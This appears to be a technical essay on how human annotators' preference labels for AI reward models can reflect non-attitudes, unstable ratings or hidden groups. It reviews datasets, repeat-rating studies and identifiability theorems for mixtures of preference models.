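Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that developers should check whether responses reflect preferences before deciding how to combine them. Modelling each group separately makes sense if the groups want different things, but if people are guessing, each group's model will only fit noise.

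### Three ways to answer without the preference in question

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that on many policy issues, many people's survey answers barely correlated with the answers they gave to the same question at another time. He called these responses non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and the results change dramatically when a survey offers a "don't know" option, which an annotator who must choose between two answers doesn't have.

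In 1995 the psychologist Paul Slovic described a less extreme problem: people often have some basis for choosing but no ready-made preference, so they construct one from whatever comes to mind. Telling people that a treatment has a 90% survival rate leads to different choices from telling them that it has a 10% mortality rate. People may also choose A over B and then give B the higher rating. This inconsistency matters here because reward models usually learn from choices, while the evidence below comes from ratings.

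People can also have firm preferences but read the question differently. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Each would give the same answer next week, so asking twice doesn't expose the problem, and a mixture model would sort them into separate groups. Ghafouri and colleagues would fix the instructions instead. Different readings can be hard to separate from different values, though, since some people may read "helpful" as "supportive" because they value support.

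Removing careless annotators doesn't solve this, because someone with no opinion on one prompt may have a strong one on the next. Non-attitudes also make real groups harder to find. In the earlier sorting example with a noise component, 169 of group A's 250 members sided with A on at least eight of the ten contested pairs, the threshold for membership. Suppose instead that each member has no opinion on five of the pairs, which differ from person to person, and answers those five at random. Only about 62 members would then reach eight, and the algorithm would class most of the others as careless.

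### Looking for repeats in two datasets

Evidence that this happens in AI training data comes from two public datasets. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) describe the first in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. They recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Many of the conversations were about contested subjects such as abortion and religion. Participants saw up to four models' replies to their first message and rated each on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a score from 1 to 100 but didn't show it. The highest-rated model then continued the conversation, offering two replies at each turn.

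In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people in the United States rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. A language model had written versions of each request at 11 levels of harm, and the researchers deliberately selected many borderline ones.

Neither PRISM nor PluriHarms was designed to ask anyone the same question twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of prompts that the same person had rated and that software scored as similar in meaning. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the two ratings differed by at least 15 points. By this measure, 19.9% of the pairs in PRISM and 35.7% in PluriHarms were inconsistent.

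Both figures include many ratings that make sense. Of PRISM's 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 of those also had identical answers. In the other 70, the person was rating two different answers, and annotators are supposed to give different answers different ratings. The paper also reports a PRISM rate of 54.9% at the same similarity threshold, based on nearly 44,000 pairs instead of about 680, and doesn't explain the difference.

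In PluriHarms, nobody rated the same prompt twice, so the researchers lowered the similarity threshold from 0.9 to 0.7. Only seven pairs of prompts qualified, and the researchers say four of them differ in substance. In one of these pairs, the first prompt asks how a school records grades and the second asks what personal details it keeps, which the researchers expected people to find more harmful. By the definitions in the paper's appendix, about 106 of the 240 inconsistent ratings come from people who rated the more harmful prompt as more harmful.

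A stricter and more informative count in the same paper includes only differences of more than 30 points between equivalent prompts and clear differences in the wrong direction between other prompts. That leaves 78 of 673 comparisons, or 11.6%.

This count still depends on one researcher's view of which prompts are equivalent. One person rated two prompts about pushing a nuclear reactor beyond its safety limits 100 and 0, but the average ratings also differed, at 80 and 65. One prompt mentions ignoring alarms and the other maximising power output, so some people may have read the second as a more ordinary engineering question. Two prompts about finding security flaws in software provide stronger evidence. Their average ratings were 48 and 49, yet 22% of people rated them more than 30 points apart, which can't easily be explained by a difference in wording that everyone read the same way.

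The result also depends on the 15-point cut-off, which is only about a seventh of the slider's length, and PRISM's slider showed no numbers. In a wider set of 3,000 PluriHarms comparisons, 37% differed by at least 15 points, but only 15% differed by at least twice the person's usual spread. A change in rating also doesn't always mean a change in preference. Someone who rates everything 20 points lower on Friday than on Monday would still choose the same answer from every pair.

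### Forty-four identical repeats

The strictest test used 44 cases from PRISM in which someone gave different ratings to the same answer, from the same model, to the same prompt. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these cases into four classes.

| Class | Cases | Example | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A standard reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model | 87, 54 |
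| Measurement artefact | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's message | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled | 1 | A reply agreeing with the user's view of people who lead insurrections | 63, 85 |

Non-attitudes make up 57% of these 44 cases, but that figure can't be applied to all labels because the cases were selected for having ratings that differed by at least 15 points. The paper doesn't give the number of identical repeats that received similar ratings. If PRISM contained 60 identical repeats in total, 42% of them would be non-attitudes. If it contained 1,000, 2.5% would be.

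The classes also depend on the researchers' interpretation, since they called a case a non-attitude when they could not think of a plausible preference behind the ratings. They cite the fact that all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and the like were non-attitudes as evidence that the classes are meaningful. But they took the type of content into account when classifying each case, so their method partly produced this pattern.

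Some of the 25 may be there because a participant never moved the slider. Kirk and colleagues report a spike of ratings at exactly 50, from people who left the slider where it started, and four of the nine PRISM examples that Ghafouri and colleagues publish include a 50. From the second turn on, participants saw two replies from the same model. If the model wrote the same reply twice, a participant might have rated one copy and ignored the other. That would be a shortcut and wouldn't show that the participant had no opinion.

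Even taken at face value, these results provide little evidence about labels on conflicts of values. Of the 26 cases involving generic or factual exchanges, 25 were non-attitudes. None of the 18 cases involving opinions, contested values or tasks such as creative writing were non-attitudes, and most were constructed preferences. The study therefore suggests that people's labels on contested questions can be unstable, but not that they record no preference. A developer could also drop greetings from the training data without losing much information about anyone's values.

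### Less consistent annotators were more permissive

Removing inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms would change the verdicts. Nobody rated a prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues measured each person's consistency by grouping the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm. They calculated how widely a person's ratings varied within each theme and divided this by the variation expected in a random set of that person's ratings. A ratio well below 1 means that the person rated prompts on the same theme similarly.

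The more consistent half of annotators, those with lower ratios, rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. Dropping the less consistent half would therefore raise the overall average by about 6.6 points, half that gap. The correlation between a person's ratio and their average harm rating was −0.65.

To see how this would affect decisions, the researchers repeatedly drew panels of five annotators and counted a prompt as harmful if a majority rated it above 50. Compared with drawing from all annotators, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The paper's headline claim is that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips 18.6% of verdicts, but 17 out of 150 is 11.3%. The two counts add up to 28, or 18.7%, so the headline figure may combine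 the effects of two opposite filters.

The filter may remove either noise or a permissive viewpoint, since noise alone could make people look permissive. Suppose careful annotators rate a prompt at 80, and someone else reads only half the prompts and rates the rest at random. Random ratings average about 50, so this person's expected rating is 65, which would make them seem 15 points more permissive without holding a permissive view. Removing them would bring the average closer to what people think.

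But a stable permissive viewpoint could also produce a high ratio. Two annotators might rate every prompt either 90 or 10, and would give the same ratings again next week. The strict one rates 105 of the 150 prompts as harmful, including nine of the ten about crime. The permissive one rates 45 as harmful, including five of the ten about crime. On the crime theme, the strict annotator's ratio is about 0.5 and the permissive one's is about 1.3. The permissive annotator looks inconsistent because they distinguish between mild and serious requests on the same subject, and the PluriHarms prompts were written to vary in severity.

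Some evidence suggests that leniency in this dataset is a real trait. Li and colleagues found that more educated, male or liberal annotators tended to give lower harm ratings. They also had GPT-4.1 predict each person's ratings of 50 prompts. Its average error was 19.6 points when given that person's ratings of the other 100 prompts, and 25.4 when given the crowd's average ratings instead. This suggests that individual differences are at least partly stable, but it doesn't show that the less consistent half of annotators are as predictable as the rest.

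In the analysis by Ghafouri and colleagues, education, gender and politics did not reliably predict a person's ratio. A filter based on the ratio is therefore unlikely to single out one of those demographic groups, but it could still single out people who share a viewpoint and not a demographic.

The best way to separate the two explanations would be to show the less consistent half the same prompts a few weeks later. If they are guessing, their ratings will change, but if they hold a permissive view, they will be lenient about the same prompts again. The existing data could give an earlier hint, because the annotators also rated three plainly harmless prompts, and those ratings averaged 6.6. Someone who guesses half the time would average about 28 on these prompts, while someone with a permissive view would average near zero.

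### Objections and replies

These annotators may not have been concentrating. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that PluriHarms excluded the eight people, out of 108, who failed any of three attention checks. The other 100 clearly distinguished harmless prompts from harmful ones, yet some still rated near-identical requests up to 100 points apart. However, three checks can easily miss occasional lapses. Someone who skims one prompt in ten has a 73% chance of passing all three, and would skim about 15 of the 150 prompts. In PRISM, people may also have had less reason to read a reply to "Hello" carefully than one about politics, so inattention could produce some of the pattern there.

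A second objection is that a better noise model could account for these errors. The researchers are sympathetic, but they note that the errors are systematic and can depend on wording or task design. A noise component that assumes every careless annotator chooses at random would miss someone who consistently reacts to alarming words.

Others point out that chatbots trained on this kind of data work well. Ghafouri and colleagues offer three possible explanations: the errors don't matter in ordinary use, models learn the right patterns despite them, or tests of chatbots rely on human ratings with the same flaws. They don't determine which is correct, or whether filtering or weighting annotators by consistency would improve a reward model.

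Cost is a weaker objection to repeating items. The paper estimates that repeating 5% of items would add $250 to a $5,000 project. It recommends at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, with at least 20 other items before each repeat.

Twenty repeated pairwise choices per person may be too few to judge individuals. A coin-flipper repeats their earlier pick half the time. Someone who picks their group's preferred answer 80% of the time, independently on each occasion, repeats their earlier pick 68% of the time. Requiring at least 14 matches out of 20 would exclude 94% of coin-flippers, but also 47% of people with real preferences. Pooling the same repeats across hundreds of annotators would give a much more precise estimate of how much disagreement persists.

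## Can pairwise choices reveal which groups exist?

Asking annotators the same question twice costs little and provides information that single labels can't, however many are collected. Suppose many anonymous annotators each label one prompt once, and half of them pick answer 1. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that three different populations fit this result equally well. In the first, everyone's choice varies at random each time they are asked. In the second, half the annotators always prefer answer 1 and half always prefer answer 2. In the third, nobody has a preference, but the form requires them to choose.

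| Population | Pick answer 1 | Change their pick when asked again | Skip if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-flippers | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two firm camps | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| No preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

A developer with one label per person sees only the first column of figures. The right response depends on the population: averaging out the noise, training a separate reward model for each group, or dropping the prompt. Any test that uses only these labels to tell two of the populations apart will be wrong at least half the time for one of them.

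An uneven split leaves nearly as much open. Let μ be the share who pick answer 1 minus the share who pick answer 2, and let α be the share of responses with no preference behind them. Persistent disagreement, τ, is 0 if all annotators have the same chance of picking answer 1, and 1 if half of them always pick each answer. If people without a preference click at random, the labels determine μ, but τ can be anything from 0 to

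1 − α − μ²

With a 70/30 split, μ is 0.4. If everyone has a preference, τ can be between 0 and 0.84. Alternatively, up to 60% of the responses could come from people with no preference.

### Asking the same person twice

To measure persistent disagreement, the developer needs to know how often two different people disagree and how often one person disagrees with themselves:

τ = 2 × (disagreement between people − disagreement of the same person asked twice)

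Two annotators drawn at random from a 70/30 split disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). If 30% of annotators change their pick when asked again, τ is 2 × (0.42 − 0.30) = 0.24.

The formula works because random variation affects both kinds of disagreement equally. If every annotator had the same 70% chance of picking answer 1, they would disagree with themselves as often as with another annotator, and τ would be zero. If instead 70% of annotators always picked answer 1 and the other 30% always picked answer 2, no one would disagree with themselves, and τ would be 0.84.

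A τ of 0.24 shows that annotators differ in some stable way, but not how many groups they form. It could come from a population in which 40% always pick answer 1 and the rest have no preference. It could also come from two opposed groups, where 80% of annotators pick answer 1 about 82% of the time and the other 20% pick it about 21% of the time. Both populations produce a 70/30 split and a 30% rate of changed picks.

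Estimating τ for a single prompt to within 0.1 of its true value, with 95% confidence, takes about 320 annotators, each asked twice. This assumes that ordinary labels have already determined the split. Averaging over many prompts requires far fewer annotators per prompt.

An annotator's two picks for the same pair must also be independent. If one annotator in five remembers their first pick and repeats it, the rate of changed picks in this example falls from 30% to 24%, and the estimate of τ rises from 0.24 to 0.36.

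### What a skip button adds

Letting people abstain would distinguish the two populations that share a τ of 0.24. In the first, 60% would abstain, while nobody in the second would, as long as its members lean one way or the other each time they choose.

Without a skip button, forced choices can even hide which answer people prefer on average. Suppose 40% prefer the short answer, 20% prefer the long one, and 40% have no preference but click the long one because it looks more thorough. The long answer gets 60% of the labels, although people with a preference favour the short one by two to one. Saravanan and colleagues prove that when the bias in these forced clicks is unknown, the labels do not determine the average preference.

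A simulation tested the combination of repeats and skipping on prompts that each called for one of three responses: averaging out noise, personalising, or asking a better question. With single forced choices, a decision rule did little better than chance. With repeats added, it could identify the prompts that needed personalisation but could not separate the other two kinds. With only a skip button added, it could identify prompts on which people had no preference but could not separate noise from stable disagreement. With both, it reliably chose the right response for all three kinds. Because the simulation follows the theory's assumptions exactly, it checks the mathematics but not how real annotators behave.

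Real annotators may skip a question because they find both answers equally good, because they cannot compare them, or because they don't want to answer. The developer needs separate buttons to distinguish these reasons. A careless annotator may also click "skip" as readily as either answer, which would make lack of opinion look more common than it is. Offering the skip button on repeated questions would help somewhat by showing whether the same people skip both times.

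### Stable is not the same as sincere

Stable differences between annotators count as persistent disagreement whatever their cause. Suppose 500 people read two answers carefully and all prefer the shorter one, while another 500 always pick the longer one without reading either. Nobody changes their pick when asked again, so τ is 1, its highest value, even though there is no conflict of values. Contractors who let the same chatbot choose for them could produce the same result.

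A developer can catch people who always click on the left by asking again with the answers' positions swapped, because their pick will switch to the other answer. The swap won't expose a habit of picking the longer answer.

Random clicking does less damage than deliberate sabotage. Suppose that on one prompt in the 1,000-person project, 90% of group A pick answer 1, 90% of group B pick answer 2, and the 650 untrusted annotators answer at random. Two annotators disagree 49% of the time, and one annotator asked twice gives different answers 39% of the time. That gives a τ of 0.21, so asking annotators twice reveals a stable difference even though most labels are noise. If the untrusted annotators instead deliberately pick answer 2 90% of the time, τ rises to 0.48. A developer who took high persistent disagreement as a sign of plural values would therefore be more confident in the sabotaged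 dataset than in the one with random answers.

### When opposite groups cancel out

*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) shows that having thousands of prompts, as developers normally do, need not help reveal the groups. Suppose half the annotators have one reward function and the other half have its exact opposite. Whatever the reward function, their picks then split evenly on every prompt, as in the photosynthesis example. In anonymous pairwise data, 250 members of group A and 250 people with the opposite values therefore look exactly like 500 people choosing by coin flip.

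Chidambaram and colleagues propose asking annotators to choose the best of three answers. If half the annotators give answers X, Y and Z rewards of 2, 0 and −2, and the other half give them −2, 0 and 2, every pairwise comparison splits evenly. But when annotators see all three answers together, few in either half choose Y, because each half has an answer it likes much better. X and Z each get 44% of the picks and Y gets 12%, whereas annotators choosing at random would give each answer a third.

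A single reward function could explain those three shares if everyone scored X and Z about 1.3 higher than Y. But then 79% of annotators would pick X over Y in a pair, and only 50% do. This mismatch between pairs and triples shows there is more than one group.

A general 2012 theorem from econometrics implies that, with unlimited annotators, one choice from each among three answers is enough to recover the whole distribution of values. The theorem assumes that rewards are weighted sums of known features, that answers vary along all of these features, including by small amounts, and that extreme weights are rare enough. An annotator who chooses at random fits this framework as someone whose weights are all zero, so random carelessness isn't an obstacle in principle.

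The theorem also assumes that the answers an annotator sees are unrelated to their values. That assumption is reasonable if the developer assigns prompts at random, but not if people write their own, since someone who asks for a prayer may have different values from someone who asks for a dirty joke. It is an open question whether the result extends to rewards that are not weighted sums, such as those of a neural network.

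Chidambaram and colleagues tested the idea on simulated people with three different personalities. Each person made one choice, picking the phrase that suited them best. The first two personalities were exact opposites, and each made up 30% of the population. The table gives the percentage of choices that the best-matching model predicted correctly for each personality.

| Training | First | Its opposite | Third |
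|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 53.2 | 51.2 | 66.6 |
| Groups inferred from pairs | 51.5 | 55.0 | 65.1 |
| Groups inferred from triples | 58.4 | 58.4 | 63.4 |
| True groups supplied | 76.0 | 77.3 | 71.0 |

Triples helped with the two opposite personalities, as the theory predicts, but the models remained far less accurate than those trained with the true groups. One choice per person carries little information, even when the choice is among three options.

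### The average is hidden too

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* proves that even the ranking of answers by average reward across annotators cannot, in general, be learned from anonymous choices. This limit also affects a developer who wants only one chatbot and might settle for the average without trying to identify groups.

Suppose about 60% of annotators pick X over Y. This could happen if everyone scores X higher by 0.41, or if 80% score X higher by 1.1 and 20% score Y higher by 6. X has the higher average reward in the first population, but Y's is higher by 0.32 in the second, so the 60% split doesn't show which answer is better by that measure.

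The average has an advantage over max-min training because it doesn't depend on where the developer sets each group's zero point. The same paper proves that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums of the groups' rewards have this advantage. The average is the weighted sum that gives each person equal weight.

Linking just two labels to the same annotator lets the developer estimate how much people's rewards vary and make an approximate correction. An exact solution is possible when somebody from every group labels every pair. If two groups pick X 90% of the time and a third picks Y 90% of the time, all three choose X with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081 and all three choose Y with probability 0.009. The odds are nine to one, or about e^2.2, and 2.2 is the sum of the three groups' reward gaps (2.2 + 2.2 − 2.2). The developer can therefore calculate the total from the unanimous labels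 and divide by three to get the average.

But only 9% of the labelled pairs in this example would be unanimous. The paper proves that, with more than three groups, any method of this type that trains the chatbot directly and converges on the right answer must discard every pair on which the groups disagree. Fitting a reward model to each group and averaging the results uses all the labels, but requires training and storing more models.

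One test simulated three groups who liked long, short and medium-length text. When trained on anonymous labels, Llama 3 8B learned a reward that agreed with the true average on 89.6% of test cases. Training on unanimous labels raised this to 93.9%. To get those labels, the researchers drew new simulated choices for each pair until all three groups agreed, which would be expensive with real people.

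Even a perfect method would have trouble measuring how strongly people feel. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) explains that choices identify a reward gap only relative to the noise in the choosing. Someone who picks Y 99.8% of the time may care six times as much as an ordinary annotator with a reward gap of 1, or may care the same amount but choose more carefully. An average of inferred rewards therefore gives careful people extra influence and careless people with strong values too little.

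### How many groups can rankings reveal?

These impossibility results concern the worst case, and real populations might be easier. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes mixtures of Bradley–Terry models as "notoriously difficult to analyze", but some positive results exist.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove in *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models* that two Bradley-Terry groups are generically identifiable from anonymous pairwise choices if there are at least five items. "Generically" means that a population chosen at random has zero probability of being an exception.

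Four items are too few to distinguish two groups because they form only six pairs, and there are seven unknowns. Each group needs three numbers to describe its rewards, since one item can serve as the zero point, and the groups' shares add one more. Five items form ten pairs and have nine unknowns. The count alone doesn't prove that there is only one solution, so Zhang and colleagues use algebraic geometry to prove it.

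Two equal groups with opposite rewards are one of the exceptions, and populations close to an exception are hard to recover in practice. Suppose the groups make up 51% and 49% of the population. On a pair where each group picks its favourite 90% of the time, the population's choices split 50.8% to 49.2%. With three answers spaced evenly in reward, just detecting that a single reward function doesn't fit would take about 77,000 labels per pair. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the developer knows every choice probability exactly.

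Full rankings carry more information than separate pairs. The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry to rankings by treating a ranking as a series of choices: the annotator picks the best answer, then the best of those remaining, and so on. Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, prove that k groups ranking m alternatives are not identifiable when

m ≤ 2k − 1

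Two groups therefore need at least four alternatives, three need six and four need eight. Four alternatives are enough for two groups, and Zhao and colleagues conjecture that the minimum is also enough for larger numbers of groups. InstructGPT's contractors ranked between four and nine answers per prompt. By this rule, four answers could support two groups and nine could support at most four.

The proof uses groups that disagree about only one answer and are indifferent among the rest. The probability of a ranking then depends only on which of the m positions that answer takes. With 2k candidate groups and at most 2k − 1 positions, some weighted combination of the groups' ranking probabilities is exactly zero for every ranking. Moving the negative terms to the other side gives two different mixtures of groups with the same distribution over rankings.

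Such coincidences may be rare. Zhao and colleagues prove that, with at least six alternatives, mixtures are generically identifiable up to a certain number of groups, which is two for six alternatives, six for eight and 24 for ten. They warn that neither result supports an earlier study of an Irish election, which fitted four voting blocs to rankings of five candidates. Another set of blocs might explain the votes equally well.

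### Why MoPLEx found only chance-level groups

*MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested these limits by training the language model Qwen-3-0.6B with expectation-maximization on simulated data. Each answer was a list of numbers, and each group ranked answers by a different number in the list. With pairwise choices, accuracy in assigning rankings to the correct group was close to random guessing for three and four groups, even with 100,000 training examples. The algorithm recovered the groups much better from longer rankings.

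These failures are consistent with the positive result for Bradley-Terry mixtures. That theorem covers two groups and assumes exact probabilities, whereas the failures involved three or four groups and a finite dataset. Its proof also relies on the specific probabilities that Bradley-Terry assigns to close and distant pairs. The simulated annotators followed strict rankings, so their choices showed which answer they preferred but not by how much.

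The test was also harder because the algorithm had to sort each choice separately. A single choice has two possible outcomes, so it can point to at most two groups. Even with perfect knowledge of three equally large groups, no method could assign more than two-thirds of single choices correctly, and with four groups the limit is half. The observed accuracy was well below these limits, so the algorithm had also failed to learn the groups. By contrast, when Chakraborty and colleagues sorted 60 simulated annotators perfectly, their algorithm used all of each person's labels together.

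Li and colleagues propose lengthening short rankings by having a language model write extra answers, which they place below all the originals. They report that over 81% of the generated answers scored below the existing ones. On UltraFeedback, a dataset that ranks four answers to each prompt by four criteria, their full method assigned 70.9% of rankings to the correct criterion, compared with about 27% for three mixtures of Bradley-Terry models and about 25% expected from guessing.

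No annotator judged the extra answers, however, so they add no evidence about anyone's values. Any benefit must come from the assumption about where they rank, or from making the model easier to train. Without them, the method's accuracy on pairs of answers fell from 75.0% to 70.7%, still above the 65.5% of a single ranking model. Four groups and four answers fall under the m ≤ 2k − 1 rule, but the rule means only that some populations of this kind are unrecoverable, and real groups may be easier to separate.

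A second test is less convincing as evidence about choices. The method assigned 57.1% of pairwise choices to the correct one of 12 demographic profiles. If the profiles are equally common and see similar prompts and answers, knowing only which of two answers was chosen can identify the correct profile at most 2/12 of the time, or about 17%. The higher figure suggests that the wording of the prompts or answers revealed the profile. Such clues could be useful to a developer, but they don't come from the choices themselves.

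### Linking two choices

*MoPLEx* also contains a simple example of what separate pairs leave out. Suppose there are four answers, and everybody prefers A and B to C and D. A is brief and B is detailed, while C is formal and D is casual. The annotators form two equal groups in one of these ways:

- First population: half rank the answers ABCD and half rank them BADC.
- Second population: half rank them ABDC and half rank them BACD.

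People who like brief answers also like formal ones in the first population, but casual ones in the second. A developer who built one chatbot for each group would need a different pair for each population.

Yet both populations give the same results for every pair. In each, annotators split evenly between A and B and between C and D, and everyone ranks A and B above C and D. Rankings of three answers can't distinguish the populations either, because the populations differ only in how the choice between A and B correlates with the choice between C and D, and no set of three answers contains both pairs.

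A full ranking of the four answers would reveal the difference, but so would two pairwise choices from the same person. In the first population, annotators who pick A also pick C, and those who pick B also pick D. In the second, those who pick A also pick D, and those who pick B also pick C. If annotators pick their group's favourite 90% of the time, independently on each pair, 82% of annotators in the first population will fit the first pattern, compared with 18% in the second. Ten annotators who label both pairs would be enough to identify the right population about 98% of the time.

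This also works when most annotators click at random. If 65% do, the share who fit the first pattern is 61% in the first population and 39% in the second, so the developer would need about 80 annotators instead of ten to reach the same confidence. Keeping an anonymous code for each annotator is therefore an easy way to make a dataset much more informative.

Linking more choices by the same person can also reveal that person's values. Chidambaram and colleagues show that if rewards are weighted sums of features, enough varied comparisons determine one person's weights. This takes at least as many comparisons as there are features, and a neural-network reward model may use thousands of features. The calculation also requires exact choice probabilities, which means asking the person each question many times. Mixture models need less data from each person because members of a group share a reward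 function.

Linked choices cannot protect the developer from an equally large hostile bloc. Suppose 200 sincere annotators come from the first population, and 200 hostile accounts imitate the second. Each of the four rankings then has 100 annotators. The counts would be the same if the sincere annotators came from the second population and the hostile accounts imitated the first, so linked choices no longer distinguish the two cases. Full rankings don't help, for the same reason that labels alone cannot tell group A from its mirror image.

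The 400 annotators' choices on the A/B and C/D pairs could also have come from 400 people flipping coins, since each combination of picks is equally common. Asking the same questions again would rule that out, because members of all four blocs would mostly repeat their choices. The developer would then know that the labels contain four stable patterns, but would need outside evidence to tell which two come from sincere people.

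## Do the list guarantees apply to reward models?

The strongest list guarantees treat each annotator as a point whose coordinates record their tastes. Real annotators only make choices, and each choice gives only a little information about one combination of those tastes.

### From picks to weights

Suppose a developer describes every answer with d numbers, called features, such as its brevity and formality. A linear reward is a weighted sum of these features. Write x for answer 1's features minus answer 2's, and β for a group's weights. The reward gap, x·β, is the sum of each difference times its weight. A member of the group picks answer 1 when

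x·β + noise > 0

If the noise is logistic with a standard deviation of about 1.8, this is exactly the Bradley-Terry model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly describes reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences.

Suppose group A gives brevity a weight of 2 and formality a weight of −1. If answer 1 is one unit briefer and three units more formal than answer 2, the score gap between them is 2 − 3 = −1, so a member picks answer 2 about 73% of the time. Someone who gives brevity a weight of −1 and formality a weight of 0 would have the same gap. In mean estimation, by contrast, each data point gives a noisy value for every coordinate.

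The closest problem with a developed theory is list-decodable linear regression, where a share w of the data follows y = x·β + noise and the list must contain an entry close to β. The label y is a number, as if annotators reported how much better answer 1 is than answer 2. Learning from such numbers is easier than learning from picks, which show only whether the number is positive.

### Too many ties

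The list guarantees hold only if the features vary enough, a condition that Karmalkar, Klivans and Kothari (2019) call anti-concentration in *List-Decodable Linear Regression*. For every direction v, the share of comparisons with x·v = 0 must be less than w. Those comparisons can't distinguish the weights β from β + v, because both predict the same labels for them.

A simple case shows why the condition is enough. Suppose group B supplies 10% of the labels, nobody makes errors, and the developer splits the dataset into ten equal parts, each of which fits some weight vector perfectly. At least one part must contain a tenth or more of B's labels. On those labels, that part's weights and B's true weights make identical predictions, so the difference between the two vectors gives zero on at least 10% of B's comparisons. Anti-concentration rules this out unless the difference is zero, so one of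 the ten vectors is exactly right. Many datasets can't be split this way, and Karmalkar and colleagues extend the argument to overlapping parts.

Features with a bell-shaped distribution pass the test because exact ties never happen, but yes/no attributes fail because ties are common. If each answer has a 50% chance of having an attribute, two random answers tie on it half the time, above the limit of 25% for group A or 10% for group B.

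Karmalkar and colleagues prove that this failure can make the usual guarantee impossible. Suppose people rate single answers, each with 20 random yes/no attributes. Half the raters, without error, give a 1 if the answer cites a source and a 0 if it doesn't. The other half do the reverse. Every answer then gets a 1 from half its raters, whatever its attributes. The data would look the same if the raters had instead judged by disclaimers or any of the other 18 attributes. A list with fewer than 20 entries must therefore miss at least one possibility, even though half the raters are reliable and the usual list size of 1/w would be two. If attributes run from 0 to 9, a similar construction hides a group with a 10% share.

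The guarantee holds again if every attribute has equal weight, whether it counts for or against an answer. Two such weight vectors are close together if they differ on only a few attributes, and ties are rarer if they differ on many. But a developer has little reason to assume that people care as much about a typo as about an invented source. A reward model built from a checklist of attributes would probably do better with graded scores, though these don't solve the next problem.

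### One pick per person

Even with bell-shaped features, single picks can reveal nothing about a minority if an equally large group has exactly opposite preferences, because the picks then split evenly on every comparison. Numeric labels would reveal more. If group A's reward gap on a comparison is 2.2, the developer would see reports of 2.2 and −2.2 and could learn the gap's size but not its sign.

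Meister and Valiant's formula implies that single labels can be uninformative about any group that makes up half the workforce or less, even if its members never make mistakes. The formula doesn't depend on how rewards relate to features, so it also applies to neural networks.

A list would then have to cover every direction in which the weights could point. With 100 features, a list needs at least 20 million entries to guarantee that one is within 60 degrees of the true weight vector. If the features are normally distributed, a vector 60 degrees off still favours the wrong answer in a third of comparisons.

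Collecting more labels from each person removes this obstacle. The minimums given earlier hold for every kind of reward model, no matter how many people the developer hires.

### What numeric labels would cost

If annotators did report numbers, one each, and the features were bell-shaped, finding a short list would be possible but would take a great deal of computation. Karmalkar and colleagues' algorithm has a running time of about d/w raised to a power that grows like 1/w⁸, where 1/w⁸ is 65,536 for group A and 100 million for group B. *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for List-Decodable Linear Regression* (2021) gives evidence that much of this difficulty is unavoidable for algorithms that use the data only through approximate averages. This class is broad but doesn't include every possible algorithm.

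Unlimited computing power wouldn't remove the error either. Das, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient List-Decodable Regression using Batches*, cite a lower limit that applies to any reasonably short list, even with infinite data:

error ≥ σ / (w√ln(1/w)), up to a constant

The formula gives 3.4σ for group A and 6.6σ for group B, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The corresponding values in mean estimation are 1.2 and 1.5 standard deviations.

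A rough calculation shows where the extra error comes from. A rival weight vector that differs from the truth by δ in one direction makes predictions within σ of the true ones whenever the feature difference in that direction is smaller than σ/δ. This happens in about 0.8σ/δ of comparisons. If δ is 8σ, that is 10% of the data, as much as group B supplies, so the developer can't easily rule the rival out.

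Preference labels are noisy enough for this to matter. If a typical reward gap is 2, the logistic noise is about 0.9 times the gap. The error limit for group B is then about six times the length of its true weight vector, while guessing that B has no preferences at all would give an error of only one times that length.

Pourali, Hashemian and Ardeshir-Larijani (2025) claim in *List-Decodable Regression via Expander Sketching* a fast method for single labels whose error shrinks to zero as data accumulate, which contradicts the lower limit. Their method sorts labels at random into buckets and treats each bucket as if it came from one source. But a random bucket mixes everybody's labels, so on average only 10% of its labels come from group B, the same as in the whole dataset. Relying on this result would be unwise.

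### Several labels from each person

Das and colleagues instead assume that each annotator supplies a batch of n labels and that a share w of the batches are genuine. Every label in the other batches can be false. Because the labels are grouped by person, the algorithm can average each person's separately, which reduces the noise in an honest person's labels without mixing in anyone else's.

The algorithm starts with a guess at the weights. For each annotator, it computes the average of prediction error times features. This average is a gradient, which shows how that person's labels would change the guess. Members of one group should have similar gradients. When the gradients in a set of annotators vary more than a single group's would, the algorithm reduces some annotators' influence or splits the set. It also limits the effect of extreme labels, then adjusts the guess until the average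 gradient is close to zero.

Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Batch List-Decodable Linear Regression via Higher Moments*, turn the problem back into mean estimation:

1. For each annotator, multiply every label by its features and average the results. With uncorrelated features on the same scale, this gives a point that equals the group's weights on average.
2. Run a list-decoding algorithm for means on these points, using higher powers of the deviations to detect small groups.
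3. For each candidate, subtract its predictions from the labels and repeat steps 1 and 2 on what remains. At least one candidate gets closer to the truth each time.
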